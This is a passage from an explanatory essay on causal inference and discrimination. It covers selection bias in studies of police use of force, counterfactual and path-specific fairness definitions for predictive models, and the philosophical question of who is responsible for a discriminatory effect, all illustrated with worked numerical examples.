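Subset ignorability fails in the invented example. If all the stopped civilians had belonged to a minority, officers would have used force on 35 per cent of the actual minority civilians and 50 per cent of the white civilians, because the white civilians had all committed an assault. Knox and colleagues prove that, when race is as good as random among all encounters, subset ignorability requires these two averages to be equal. For this to hold when there are no anti-white stops, jaywalkers and people who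 commit assault must face the same risk of force.

With anti-white stops, the averages can also match by coincidence. In one of the rejoinder's examples, two-sevenths of potential stops are for assault, four-sevenths are anti-minority and one-seventh are anti-white. Officers would use force on a minority civilian in 100 per cent of the assault stops, 75 per cent of the anti-minority stops and 50 per cent of the anti-white stops. The minority stops are then one-third assault stops and two-thirds anti-minority stops, with an average of 83 per cent. The white stops are two-thirds assault stops and one-third anti-white stops, which also average 83 per cent. Knox and colleagues call the assumption "knife-edge" because a slight change to any of these numbers would make the averages differ.

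They prove that unless civilians' race is as good as randomly assigned across encounters, subset ignorability can hold only if selection bias exactly cancels omitted-variable bias. Even randomly assigning civilians of different races to encounters could not guarantee the assumption, because officers would still choose whom to stop.

Gaebler and colleagues had accused Knox and colleagues of wrongly calling their own assumptions necessary. Knox and colleagues concede that some of their wording was imprecise and say they regret any confusion, but they reject the counterexamples offered against them. They say that one left out the unmeasured cause U and that another relied on carefully chosen numbers. A third, they say, left out the effect of race on stops, and its authors later acknowledged the omission and withdrew the example.

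Subset ignorability can hold because of how prosecutors make decisions, though, and not only by coincidence. If a prosecutor sees only the file, the officer's suspicion can affect the charge only through what the file contains. An analyst with the same file can then block the path A → S ← U → Y by comparing cases with identical files, just as recording qualifications blocked it for the admissions committee. The bias also disappears if one of the arrows on that path is missing, as the rejoinder concedes. The assumption is therefore reasonable when a prosecutor decides from the file alone and the analyst has nearly everything in it.

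Fryer's comparison of stopped civilians in New York is much harder to defend than the study of charging. The officer who uses force is often the one who made the stop, and the same suspicion can influence both decisions without appearing fully in any record. Gaebler and colleagues themselves call the use of force by officers a difficult case, because it is hard to imagine changing a civilian's race after the officer has begun to act. Their framework supports studies like the one on charging, but it does not justify Fryer's comparison.

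### When the records overstate discrimination

The claim that records understate discrimination depends partly on the third assumption, that anti-minority stops are no more likely to lead to force than always-stop encounters. The example of assault and jaywalking makes this look obvious. But the officers who stop minority civilians for trivial reasons may also be the most violent ones. (The rejoinder points readers to work by Humphreys on how changing the assumptions alters the bias.)

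Suppose again that officers see 1,000 civilians of each race, with 100 always-stop encounters in each group. Ordinary officers handle these and use force in 10 per cent of them, whatever the civilian's race. A few aggressive officers make another 100 stops, all of minority civilians whom they would have ignored if the civilians had been white. They use force in 60 per cent of these stops, and would use it at the same rate against anyone else they stopped.

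The records show force against 70 of 200 minority civilians, or 35 per cent, and 10 of 100 white civilians, or 10 per cent. The 25-point gap is larger than three of the four effects:

- The direct effect among the stopped is zero, because no officer takes race into account after making a stop.
- The total effect in all encounters is 6 points, since force follows 7 per cent of sightings of minority civilians and 1 per cent of sightings of white civilians.
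- The total effect among the stopped is 20 points, because 60 of the 300 stops led to force that would not have occurred if the civilian had been of the other race.

The gap would still exceed all three if the 60 per cent were 50 or 70. If subset ignorability holds, the records neither understate nor overstate the direct effect. They understate discrimination if anti-minority stops are less violent than always-stop encounters, and overstate it if anti-minority stops are more violent.

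The total effect among stopped minority civilians is 30 points, so the records still understate it here. This result does not depend on the third assumption, because the correction adds ρ times the white force rate, which can't be negative. The objection therefore doesn't apply to Knox and colleagues' estimate of 307,000 incidents, though it does apply to the ranges in the table of New York results.

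### The causal risk ratio

In *A Note on Posttreatment Selection in Studying Racial Discrimination in Policing*, Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2021) raise a different objection. Even a perfectly estimated effect among stopped people can have the opposite sign from the effect among everyone officers see.

Here is an invented case in which that happens. Officers see 900 white civilians and 100 minority civilians. In 20 per cent of encounters they would stop the civilian only if that person were from a minority, in 10 per cent only if the person were white, and in the rest they would not stop the person in either case. They use force in 60 per cent of minority stops and 50 per cent of white stops. Minority civilians are therefore more likely to be stopped and more likely to face force once stopped, and being from a minority raises the risk of force per encounter from 5 to 12 per cent.

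In a hypothetical example, officers stop 90 white civilians and use force against 45 of them, and stop 20 minority civilians and use force against 12. None of these 110 people would have been stopped, or hurt, if they had been of the other race. Being a minority civilian therefore causes 12 uses of force and prevents 45, an average effect of −30 percentage points, even though the rate of force is higher for the minority civilians stopped (60% versus 50%). This reversal comes from the anti-white stops, which Knox and colleagues' second assumption rules out. It also requires most of the people stopped to be white.

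Zhao and colleagues prefer the causal risk ratio, which divides the risk of force per encounter for minority civilians by the risk for white civilians. They show with Bayes' rule that

causal risk ratio = ratio of force rates in the records × (odds that a stopped civilian belongs to a minority / odds that a civilian in an encounter does).

In the assault and jaywalking example, the ratio in the records is 35/40, or 0.875. The odds are 2 among stopped civilians and 1 in all encounters, so the causal risk ratio is 1.75, which matches the ratio of the 7 and 4 per cent risks. The formula still requires mandatory reporting and treatment ignorability, but not the second or third assumption. An analyst needs to know the racial mix of encounters but not how many there were.

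In the New York records, the rate of force against Black civilians is 1.29 times the rate against white civilians. Zhao and colleagues used two national surveys to estimate the racial mix of encounters. With the Current Population Survey, restricted to the metropolitan area within New York State, the causal risk ratio is 13.6. With the Police-Public Contact Survey, which covers people's dealings with the police, it is 32.3 using data for the whole country and 16.7 using data for large metropolitan areas.

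These estimates are very large but crude. Neither survey counts encounters, defined here as an officer seeing a civilian. If Black people spend more time where officers patrol, their share of encounters is higher than their share of residents, and the true ratio is lower. If the odds that an officer sees a Black rather than a white civilian were twice the odds in the Current Population Survey, the ratio would fall from 13.6 to 6.8. The odds would have to be 13.6 times as high for the effect to disappear. The analysis also lacks data on what civilians were doing, so some of the estimated effect of race may have other causes. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this but consider it highly implausible that it could explain the whole result.

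Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis by precinct, using census counts of residents. In several precincts the estimated ratio was above 30, and most of the highest estimates came from wealthy parts of Manhattan and Brooklyn. These estimates are especially unreliable because few Black people live in some of these areas but many may pass through. When Zhao and colleagues assumed that one encounter in ten involved someone from elsewhere in the city, the most extreme estimates moved closer to the rest. For the same reason, Knox and colleagues had warned against using counts of residents as a stand-in for encounters.

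### Choosing a question before choosing a method

More recent work tries to get better information about encounters or to estimate a quantity that avoids the problem. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) proposes new estimands for New York and uses mobility data and a sensitivity analysis for assumptions that may fail. *A scalable Bayesian double machine learning framework* (2025) estimates an effect that does not condition on having been stopped. *Post-treatment problems* shows that if there are no anti-white stops, stop records alone are enough to estimate the force rate that people in always-stop encounters would face if they were white, because it equals the rate among stopped white civilians. Estimating how often officers would stop minority civilians, however, also requires the total number of encounters with them.

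The table compares the main quantities. All of them also require race to be as good as random, given the covariates, at the point where the comparison begins. The last column gives the values for the assault and jaywalking example, where the gap in the records is −5 points and the ratio is 0.875.

| Estimand | Population | Data needed | Question it answers | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
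| Total effect in all encounters | Everyone officers see | Stop records and the number of encounters with each group | How much does race change the risk of force when an officer sees someone? | +3 points |
| Causal risk ratio | Everyone officers see | Stop records and the racial mix of encounters | How many times higher is that risk for minority civilians? | 1.75 |
| Total effect among the stopped | Everyone officers stop | Stop records and ρ, the share of minority stops due to race; gives only a range | How much does race change the risk of force for these people, including through the stop itself? | +13 points (range 8 to 20) |
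| Total effect among stopped minority civilians | Minority civilians whom officers stop | Stop records and ρ | How much of the force against them would not have happened if they had been white? | +15 points |
| Direct effect among the stopped | Everyone officers stop | Stop records that include every common cause of stops and force | Do officers treat people differently by race after stopping them? | +10 points |
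| Second-stage effect | Everyone whose case reaches the second decider | Nearly all the information that decider used | Does the second decider treat similar cases differently by perceived race? | Does not apply: the same officer makes both decisions |

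## What counterfactual definitions of fairness assume about selection

Computer scientists who want a predictive model to treat people fairly ask what would have happened if a person had been of another race or sex, which is much the same question that researchers ask about police stops. The model learns from records of people already admitted, hired or arrested, and the usual definitions of fairness work only if those people entered the records in a very particular way.

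### Counterfactual and path-specific fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Write Ŷ for the prediction and X for the recorded characteristics other than the protected attribute A. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for all values x, y, a and a′,

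P(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a).

Changing A also changes whatever A affects. If sex affects school grades, a woman's grades would have been different had she been a man, but the prediction still has to stay the same.

To calculate this, an analyst needs a causal model with noise terms, which represent everything about a person that the recorded variables leave out. The analyst infers a person's noise terms from the record, changes A, and recalculates the rest.

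In their main example, Kusner and his co-authors predict students' first-year law school grades from their college grades and their scores on the LSAT, the entrance test. The data cover 21,790 students at 163 American law schools, according to *Contrastive Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019). A simple version of the method models a college grade as the average for the student's sex plus a personal deviation, the noise term. Suppose women in the data average 3.4 and men 3.2. A woman with 3.6 and a man with 3.4 are both 0.2 above the average for their sex, so a predictor that uses only the deviations treats them alike. The predictor is counterfactually fair under this model because changing a student's sex doesn't change the deviation.

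Some effects of an attribute such as sex may be acceptable, so Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, define discrimination as an effect of the attribute along particular disallowed paths. They cite a 1996 case in which an American appeals court asked whether an employer would have acted the same if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same". They interpret this as a natural direct effect, with the applicant's job-related characteristics as the mediators. Their method looks for the probability distribution closest to the data among those where the disallowed effect is zero or within a chosen tolerance, and makes predictions from it.

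Path-specific fairness requires someone to decide which causal paths to disallow. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) describes an admissions committee that accepts the effect of race through preparation for college but rejects its effect through test scores, which may reflect access to tutoring. Silvia Chiappa and William Isaac made a similar choice for the Berkeley data, treating the direct path from sex to admission as unfair and the path through department as fair. If every path is disallowed, path-specific fairness becomes counterfactual fairness.

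### As if sex had been randomised

Most of these models assume that the protected attribute has no causes in the model and shares no causes with other variables, and that the noise terms are independent of one another. Together, these assumptions imply ignorability, meaning that a person's potential grades, X(a), are independent of their sex, A, as they would be if an experimenter had assigned sex by lottery among the people in the data. This follows because X(a) depends only on the value a and on the noise terms behind grades, which are independent of whatever determined the person's sex.

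*Counterfactual fairness with partially known causal graph* shows that analysts who assume the attribute has no causes can achieve counterfactual fairness as if they knew the whole graph. But this assumption does not rule out selection, which is easy to forget. Kusner and colleagues write that if A and Y are associated and unconfounded, "as expected for demographic attributes", then A causes Y. Nabi and Shpitser similarly set aside confounding because gender is randomised at conception.

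Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, explain what ignorability means for the law-school data. It assumes that if the men who applied had been born female, all of them would still have gone to college and taken the LSAT, and their results as a group would have matched those of the women who actually applied. Most men at college in the 1950s would probably not have gone if they had been born female. The assumption is less absurd today, but it is still doubtful if society discourages some women from a legal career.

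### Ignorability under selection

Fawkes and colleagues grant that ignorability is roughly true of birth sex in a country's whole population, and ask when it remains true among the people in a dataset. They prove that a model of the usual kind can give the right counterfactuals only if X(a) is independent of A given S = 1. They call this ignorability under selection, and show that it is equivalent to a condition on selection rates:

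P(S(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′).

S(a′) is whether a person would have entered the data if their attribute had taken the other value. For women with a given record, the left side is their chance of entering the data relative to the average for women. The right side is the chance they would have had as men, relative to the average for men.

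Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women could apply to a law school. Half of each group has high grades, and sex has no effect on grades. Men apply with probability 0.4 whatever their grades. Women with high grades also apply with probability 0.4, but discouragement reduces the probability to 0.1 for women without high grades. The applicants are then 200 men with high grades, 200 men without, 200 women with high grades and 50 women without.

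The condition fails because women with high grades apply at 1.6 times the average rate for women (0.25), whereas as men they would have applied at the average rate for men. Among applicants, 80 per cent of women and 50 per cent of men have high grades, and an analyst who assumes ignorability has to attribute this difference to an effect of sex on grades. The resulting model implies that at least 75 of the 200 female applicants with high grades would have had lower grades as men, when in fact none of them would.

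Fawkes and colleagues give three ways to justify the assumption: there is no selection, as in a census; selection is unrelated to the relevant variables, as in a random sample; or the effects of selection happen to cancel exactly, which is hard to argue for in practice. None of these fits the law-school data.

They do not apply their analysis to race because they reject ignorability for race even in the whole population, before anyone is selected. A child's race is correlated with family education, income and neighbourhood, so it can't be treated as if it were assigned by lottery.

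### A test, and the Adult dataset

The condition on selection rates also gives a test. A probability cannot exceed 1, so if the condition holds, no group of women with the same record can enter the data with a chance greater than the women's overall selection rate divided by the men's. Fawkes and colleagues calculated this limit for three datasets that fairness researchers often use:

| Dataset | Women in the data | Women in the population | Limit |
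|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income, United States) | 33% | 50.9% | 0.475 |
| German Credit | 31% | 51.5% | 0.421 |
| Law school | 43.8% | 49.7% | 0.789 |

(The paper also prints 0.753 for the law-school limit, but the percentages it lists give 0.789.)

The Adult dataset contains 48,842 people from a 1994 US census database, and researchers use it to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Its compilers applied fixed rules, such as requiring positive working hours and yearly earnings above $100. Any woman in the database who met the rules had a chance of 1 of being included, well above 0.475. Therefore, no model with independent noise and an uncaused attribute can give the right counterfactuals for the Adult data, whatever the true causes of income.

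No such rule guarantees anyone a place in the law-school data, so the test does not settle that case. Passing the test is also weak evidence that ignorability holds. The invented law school passes, because no group of women applies at a rate above 0.4 and the limit is 0.25/0.4, or 0.625, but ignorability fails there.

Path-specific methods have the same problem, because they usually need independent noise to identify the effect along each path. Nabi and Shpitser tested their method on the Adult data, as did Chiappa, but Fawkes and colleagues point out that nothing guarantees those effects are identified there. Analysts can allow dependent noise by drawing selection as a two-headed arrow, as Chen and colleagues do, but then the effect may not be identified. Nabi and Shpitser say that nobody can remove an unidentified discriminatory effect without further assumptions, and that "failure today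 and a better method tomorrow" is preferable to an improper correction.

### What a "fair" predictor then guarantees

Suppose an analyst fits a model with the usual assumptions and builds a predictor that is counterfactually fair under that model. Ignorability implies that if the women in the data had been men, they would have received favourable predictions at the same rate as the actual men. Counterfactual fairness implies that the women's predictions would not have changed, so women and men receive favourable predictions at the same rate.

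Fawkes and colleagues prove this in general and conclude that, when the model's counterfactuals are wrong, the method guarantees only equal prediction rates in the selected data. An analyst could obtain equal rates without any causal model.

Equal admission rates can be unfair by the method's own standard. If the invented law school admits everyone with high grades, it takes 80 per cent of the women and 50 per cent of the men. This policy is in fact counterfactually fair, because sex has no effect on grades. But a predictor that is fair according to the fitted model must admit equal shares of women and men. If it admits half of each sex, it can take all 200 men with high grades but only 125 of the 200 women with high grades. The other 75 women lose their places because women with lower grades did not apply.

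Fawkes and colleagues give the example of a disability that halves the time a person can study each day. Someone who does well enough to apply to law school despite it is probably an exceptional candidate. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the disability lowers college grades by 0.5 points on average, but only people with strong grades apply, so applicants with and without the disability both average 3.3. A model fitted to the applicants' data would then estimate that the disability has no effect on grades. It would rate a disabled applicant with 3.3 as average, although that applicant might have had 3.8 without the disability. Correcting for this kind of disadvantage was one of the main attractions of counterfactual fairness.

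### Direct, indirect and spurious parts

Plečko and Bareinboim do not reduce fairness to a single condition. They split the observed gap into three parts, using a template with the attribute A, mediators M, the outcome Y, and covariates C that A does not affect but that may be associated with it. The spurious part is

P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1 | A = 0),

which compares how the two groups would fare if everyone had A = 0. Under ignorability it is zero, so it measures how far the groups differ for reasons other than an effect of A.

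An invented university gives each applicant a baseline 20 per cent chance of admission. Being over 30 raises that chance by 30 percentage points, applying to a science department raises it by 20, and being a woman lowers it by 5. Among applicants, 60 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women are over 30, and at every age 50 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women choose science. The university therefore admits 48 per cent of the men and 32 per cent of the women.

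| Part of the 16-point gap | Difference it comes from | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The university's treatment of women and men of the same age in the same department | −5 |
| Indirect | The departments that women and men choose | −5 |
| Spurious | The ages of the women and men who apply | −6 |

In Plečko and Bareinboim's main model, A and C are associated because of some unmeasured, possibly historical, background. An appendix to a later version of their work replaces that background with selection that depends on A and C. In the example, half of all potential applicants of each sex might be over 30, with 30 per cent of older men and younger women applying, and 20 per cent of younger men and older women. Plečko and Bareinboim prove that the formulas for all three parts stay the same. The spurious part is still −6 points, but it now measures the effect of differences in how the two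 groups were selected. Nobody can tell from the data alone which interpretation is right.

The appendix covers only selection that depends on the attribute and recorded covariates. If the university's file had no column for age, an analyst using the same formulas would report a direct part of −11 points and a spurious part of zero, even though the university had behaved the same way. The missing ages would produce a two-headed arrow between sex and admission, and Plečko and Bareinboim state that none of their measures are identified when such an arrow is present. In the survey of promotions, an analyst using the formulas would report the whole 20-point gap as direct even if the firm ignored sex.

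### Is a selection-induced disparity unfair?

Suppose the university offers no childcare, and this is why older women seldom apply. Should the six spurious points count against it?

On one view, definitions of fairness should not count spurious differences created by selection. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (Traag and Waltman, 2022) defines bias as an unjustified direct causal effect, which excludes them. Individual cases also provide a good argument for this view. Every woman over 30 who applied received the same 30-point advantage as a man over 30. No applicant would have gained if the other applicants' ages had been different, so it is hard to identify an applicant whom the six-point difference harmed.

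The opposing argument is that associations between an attribute and other characteristics often have an unjust history. Kusner and colleagues describe a city that uses arrest records to decide where to send police. Segregated housing has sorted residents into neighbourhoods by race, and neighbourhoods with more police have more arrests, even if people everywhere break the law equally often. A decision based on neighbourhood then passes an old injustice on to people who had no part in it. Plečko and Bareinboim allow for this in their method for repairing outcomes, which sets all three parts to zero, including the spurious one, unless the decider can defend some variables as a business necessity.

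This argument is convincing when the people in the data are themselves disadvantaged, as residents of a heavily policed neighbourhood are. It works less well for selection. If the lack of childcare wronged anyone, it wronged the older women who never applied and so are not in the data. The six points don't measure how badly it treated them, either. If the university had instead discouraged younger women, whom it admits less often, women's admission rate would have risen, although the exclusion could have been just as objectionable. When selection happens after the decision, as in the survey, the gap has no bearing on how anyone was treated. If a firm had ignored sex when promoting people and then changed its promotions to close the gap in the survey replies, it would begin to discriminate.

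A disparity caused by selection is not unfair in itself, though the process that produced it may be. To judge that process, we need to know who is missing from the data and why. The spurious part of a disparity can be the same size whether it comes from selection or from a shared history, so we cannot tell from its size which moral question we face.

One possible defense of counterfactual fairness is that a law school owes fairness only to the people who actually apply. Fawkes and colleagues consider a version of this defense that changes an applicant's sex at the moment of application. They object that college grades and LSAT scores come before that moment, so the change should not affect them. The right test would change the sex on the form and leave everything else alone, which is not what counterfactual fairness does. They also consider limiting the comparison to people who would have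 applied regardless of their sex, but nobody can identify these people.

The reply is a reasonable account of what a decision-maker owes to each applicant, and it fits a law against treating someone less favourably, but it gives the disabled applicant no credit for what they overcame. It also suits an admissions office better than a police officer, who first chooses which people to deal with. And it doesn't solve the statistical problem, because an analyst without data on the applicants' qualifications still cannot tell whether changing the sex on the form would have changed the decision.

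### Bounds and unresolved findings

If the data do not determine the value of a fairness measure, an analyst can report the range of values consistent with the data. Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment*, use the FCI algorithm to find the causal graphs that fit the data, then discard those that contradict expert knowledge. For each remaining graph, they draw many random models consistent with the data and calculate the measure in each. The spread of the results gives an interval.

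They applied this to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Plečko and Bareinboim report that in Broward County, Florida, it classified non-white people as high risk 9 percentage points more often than white people. Rho and colleagues found a positive spurious effect on the score for African-Americans compared with everyone else. They say spurious effects result from background factors such as birthplace. But the data contain only people whom the justice system had already dealt with, so some of the effect could come from who gets arrested.

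An analyst can also assume different amounts of selection and see how much a fairness measure changes. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) does this for counterfactual fairness, the total effect and the spurious effect, under the added assumption that counterfactual fairness is identified.

Better methods still require a believable causal graph. Suk (2026) points out in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* that causal measures can explain a disparity only if the graph is accurate and someone has justified the choice of permissible paths.

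Zanna, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Humility*, show how much the choice of graph can matter. They ran three discovery algorithms on the same Adult data:

- PC drew a direct arrow from sex to salary, along with several indirect paths.
- GES also found a path from sex to salary, but none from race.
- FCI found no fully directed path to salary from sex, race or age, only one from marital status.

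PC and GES assume that there is no selection and no unmeasured common cause. FCI allows for both, but if sex affects who is in the data, FCI cannot draw an arrow out of sex, even when all its tests are correct. The lack of such an arrow therefore does not show that sex has no effect on salary, or that selection explains the gap.

Zanna and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a causal claim about fairness should disclose the assumptions that matter, keep the claim open to challenge from other defensible models, accept "unresolved" as a legitimate finding, and match the strength of any action to the evidence and the stakes. They warn that failing to establish unfairness does not establish fairness, and that the risk of serious harm can justify precautions before the evidence is conclusive. They would label each claim stable, assumption-sensitive or unresolved. The claim that sex directly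 affects salary in the Adult data is assumption-sensitive at best, because the arrow from sex to salary disappears under the only one of the three algorithms that allows for selection.

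## Whose act a direct link represents

Even after an analyst has ruled out selection, recorded every common cause, and established that sex has a direct effect on a decision, two steps remain in the argument from a disparity to a discriminator. Step 5 equates the direct effect with the decider treating people differently because of their sex, and step 6 concludes that the decider discriminates. The arrow A → Y means that the decision depends on sex. The graph doesn't include deciders, so we need other information to know who made the decision depend on sex.

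### One effect, three graphs

In an invented example, a research council receives 1,000 proposals from men and 1,000 from women, all of similar merit. It funds 300 of the men and 200 of the women, and we know that sex causes the difference. An analyst who has only the applicants' sex (A) and the council's decisions (Y) draws A → Y. The panel members who approve the grants are the obvious suspects.

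The council then releases the referees' scores. The panel funded exactly the proposals that scored at least 7, without looking at names, but the referees gave women lower scores. The graph becomes A → score → Y, and the suspected discrimination is now the referees' rather than the panel's.

Finally, the analyst obtains the proposals and learns that the referees had not seen the names either. The referees gave a score of at least 7 to 40 per cent of confidently worded proposals and 10 per cent of cautiously worded ones, and these rates were the same for men and women. Two-thirds of the men and one-third of the women wrote confidently, which accounts for exactly 300 grants to men and 200 to women. The graph is now A → wording → score → Y, and nobody at the council reacted to an applicant's sex.

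All three graphs correctly describe the same 10-point effect. As with the minimum height rule, adding a variable turned a direct link into a chain.

Traag and Waltman define a bias as an unjustified direct effect, and a disparity as a direct or indirect effect that includes a bias somewhere along the path. With only sex and decisions in the model, the council has a sex bias in funding. Once the scores are included, the sex bias is in scoring, and funding shows a sex disparity. If we add wording and think it unfair to reward confidence, the referees have a wording bias, which produces a sex disparity in both scores and funding. Traag and Waltman likewise say that the power company in *Griggs* had no racial bias in hiring, but had a "diploma bias" that caused a racial disparity.

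They also point out that adding a mediator can remove a bias from the model but does not change the total effect, so claims about disparities are less sensitive to the choice of variables. But a more detailed graph can still change whether we call the total effect a disparity, because that depends on whether each link is justified. Traag and Waltman regard this as an ethical question that we cannot answer with data. If confident wording were a fair sign of a well-planned project, and women wrote more cautiously for reasons that involved no injustice, the 10-point effect would not be a disparity by their definition.

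Even a direct effect that runs through the decider's own reasons may be acceptable. A theatre director who considers only women for the part of Lady Macbeth treats actors differently because of their sex, but few people would call this wrong. Step 5 is correct in this case, yet step 6 is false if "discriminates" implies wrongdoing.

### Who answers for the effect

When a person's trait affects a decision, that alone does not make the person accountable for the effect. In Traag and Waltman's example of research funding, the review panel, not the applicants, should be accountable for any bias in its decisions. Phrases such as "the effect of race on arrests" make this easy to forget because they mention a trait of the person arrested but not the officer.

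More than one party may be at fault. If referees mark women down and the panel applies their scores mechanically, the referees have treated women worse. The panel may have been careless, especially if it had seen the same pattern in earlier years. Carelessness is a different charge from direct discrimination and requires different evidence, such as what the panel knew about the scores.

Finding the right link also matters for choosing a remedy. Traag and Waltman imagine that women unfairly have to do more childcare than men, and that employers are less likely to hire people who do a lot of it, whatever their sex. A policy against sex bias in hiring would have no effect, because employers are not responding to sex. A quota for women would reduce the hiring gap, but it would also make it harder for men who look after children to find work and easier for women who do not.

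### Institutional wrongs without a direct link

The absence of a direct link does not show that an institution did nothing wrong, either. At Berkeley, most of the gap in admission rates between men and women came from differences in which departments they applied to. Suppose some departments had discouraged women in their brochures, or paid female graduate students less than equally qualified men. Women who knew this might have applied elsewhere, and the indirect path A → M → Y would then include something the university had done wrong, even if every admissions committee ignored sex. The graph would look the same if women had preferred other subjects for their own reasons.

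Some institutional acts cannot appear in a model of individual applicants. Suppose a university administration cuts places in every programme that attracts many women. English loses half its places, while mechanical engineering loses none. Each department then admits its best applicants regardless of sex. In a file with one row per applicant, the policy is the same in every row, so the analyst cannot estimate its effect. Department choice seems to explain why fewer women get in, although the administration made English harder to enter because many women applied there. To estimate the policy's effect, an analyst would have to compare universities with different policies, or the same university before and after the cuts.

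### Who acted when selection produced the gap

A gap that comes from selection may still be someone's fault. The term "selection bias" doesn't specify how people came to be in the data or whether anyone wronged them along the way.

Someone earlier in the process may have selected people unfairly. Suppose 100 men and 100 women register with a recruitment agency, and 40 of each are highly skilled. The agency sends an employer all 40 highly skilled men and 40 of the other men, but only the 40 highly skilled women. The employer ignores sex and hires 75 per cent of the highly skilled candidates and 25 per cent of the others. It hires 40 of the 80 men (50 per cent) and 30 of the 40 women (75 per cent). The employer's records seem to show discrimination against men, but it was the agency that discriminated, and it did so against women. The employer would be right to cite selection bias in its defence,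 but that bias resulted from the agency's misconduct.

People may also select themselves for reasons that involve no wrongdoing. Nobody discriminated in the earlier example of a graduate programme, where the committee ignored sex and admitted a smaller share of women only because rival universities had recruited many of the best-qualified ones. In real cases, earlier injustice may have shaped people's preferences, but an admissions file seldom helps identify who was responsible.

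Third, people may stay away because they expect to be treated badly. Suppose the same programme had ignored complaints of harassment for years, so many of the best-qualified women went elsewhere. A new committee that ignores sex could then have the same file as before. The programme would bear some blame because its past conduct caused the selection, even though the new committee does not discriminate. It would be much less to blame if women had stayed away because of a false rumour.

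Finally, the analyst may have created the pattern by choosing whom to include. Traag and Waltman discuss a 2020 study of scientific mentors, which reported that young researchers with female mentors received fewer citations than those with male mentors. Its authors suggested that women might benefit from male mentors. Critics objected to the study's data and its definition of mentorship, among other things, and its authors later retracted the article. Traag and Waltman suggest a further problem: the study included only people who had stayed active in science.

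To see how this could mislead, suppose 100 young women have female mentors and 100 have male mentors, and half of each group are talented. Talented women receive 20 citations each and the others 5, whoever their mentor is. All the talented women stay in science, as do 30 of the 50 others with female mentors and 10 of the 50 others with male mentors. Among those who stay, women with female mentors average 14.4 citations and women with male mentors average 17.5. Yet the mentors have no effect on citations, and giving every woman a male mentor would drive more women out of science. Traag and Waltman offer their model only as a possible explanation of the study's result.

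| How people entered the data | Selector | Decider | Possible charge against the selector | Possible charge against the decider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfair selection by an earlier official | Recruitment agency | Employer | Direct discrimination | None, unless it knew or should have known that the list was unfair |
| Free choice | Applicants | Admissions committee | None | None |
| Expected mistreatment | Applicants | Graduate programme | None | The conduct that kept people away, and any unfair treatment of those who applied |
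| The analyst's choice of sample | Researcher | Mentors, or whoever else is under study | Careless research | None |

The charges in the table concern only what selection can explain. In any of these cases, the decider may also discriminate against the people who reach them.

Nobody has discriminated if the gap comes only from free choice or from the analyst's sample. In the other two cases, evidence of selection shifts the blame to another person or an earlier act. Sometimes the same institution is responsible for both the selection and the later decision. If police officers stop Black people more readily, there can be a racial disparity in shootings even if officers ignore race when deciding whether to fire. Traag and Waltman note that training in the use of force would not remove such a disparity, but changing where or how intensively officers patrol might.

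### What discrimination requires of an agent

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Discrimination* starts by defining discrimination against someone as disadvantaging them because of a trait they have. Philosophers disagree about what "because of" means, and what we need to know about the decider depends on which meaning we use.

On a motivational account, the decider must believe the victim has the trait and treat this as a reason to disadvantage them. Benjamin Eidelson holds that it need not be the main reason, and Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen holds that the belief may be false. The employer who wrongly believes an applicant is Muslim therefore also discriminates on this account. The council's referees do not discriminate directly, because they reacted only to wording. Unconscious bias is harder to classify. Eidelson argues that people can act for reasons they are unaware of, but critics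 think this treats conscious and unconscious discrimination as too similar.

On an explanatory account, it is enough that the victim's trait causally explains the disadvantage. This account is the closest to an arrow in a graph, but it has some awkward consequences. Suppose a manager fires a woman because she is a woman, but a more senior manager would have fired her anyway for leaking trade secrets. Her sex made no difference to whether she lost her job, yet the manager seems to have discriminated. Eidelson adds a case in which a landlord rejects a tenant because of her religion, which she holds because her parents taught it to her. Their teaching also helps explain the rejection, but it would be strange to say that the landlord discriminated because of what her parents taught her.

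The explanatory account also covers indirect discrimination, since a woman's sex can help explain why a minimum height excludes her. To separate direct from indirect discrimination, a supporter of this account can require the explanation to pass through a representation of the trait, either in the decider's mind or in the wording of the policy. Step 5 requires the same. A file that contains only people's sex and the decisions made about them does not show how the decider represented anyone.

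In *Discrimination and Social Meaning*, Hellman holds that a policy, as well as a person, can discriminate directly by treating people differently on the basis of a trait. A clerk who applies a written rule against hiring women would therefore carry out direct discrimination even if they disliked the rule. Discrimination in this neutral sense is common. For example, a law firm that hires only people who have passed the bar exam discriminates against those who have not.

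To show that discrimination is wrong, we need a further argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several, which direct attention to different facts about the agent:

- Lippert-Rasmussen emphasises harm, especially to people who are already badly off. Much of this harm builds up from many small acts, which makes it difficult to say how much any one person is responsible for.
- Eidelson emphasises disrespect. The agent fails to give someone's interests the weight they deserve, so we have to know how the agent reached the decision.
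- Hellman asks whether the act demeans someone, given its social meaning and the agent's power over that person. The agent need not intend to demean anyone.

These philosophers also disagree about practices like the council's. Eidelson does not consider indirect discrimination to be discrimination in the moral sense, though he thinks there can be good reasons to prohibit it by law. Sophia Moreau considers it a form of negligence, in which the agent fails to treat other people's interests as equally important. Hellman argues that it can compound an earlier injustice. If women write cautiously because people used to punish them for sounding confident, referees who penalise caution add to that injustice. Her argument could also apply to an employer who relies on an agency's unfair shortlist.

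So a direct link is not enough for step 6 on any of these accounts of wrongful discrimination. This matters because, according to the encyclopedia, people often hear the word "discrimination" as an accusation even when the speaker has defined it neutrally.

### Is sex or race a separable cause?

So far we have treated sex and race as causes that we can separate from everything else about a person. Some critics reject this, and if they are right, the direct link may have no clear meaning.

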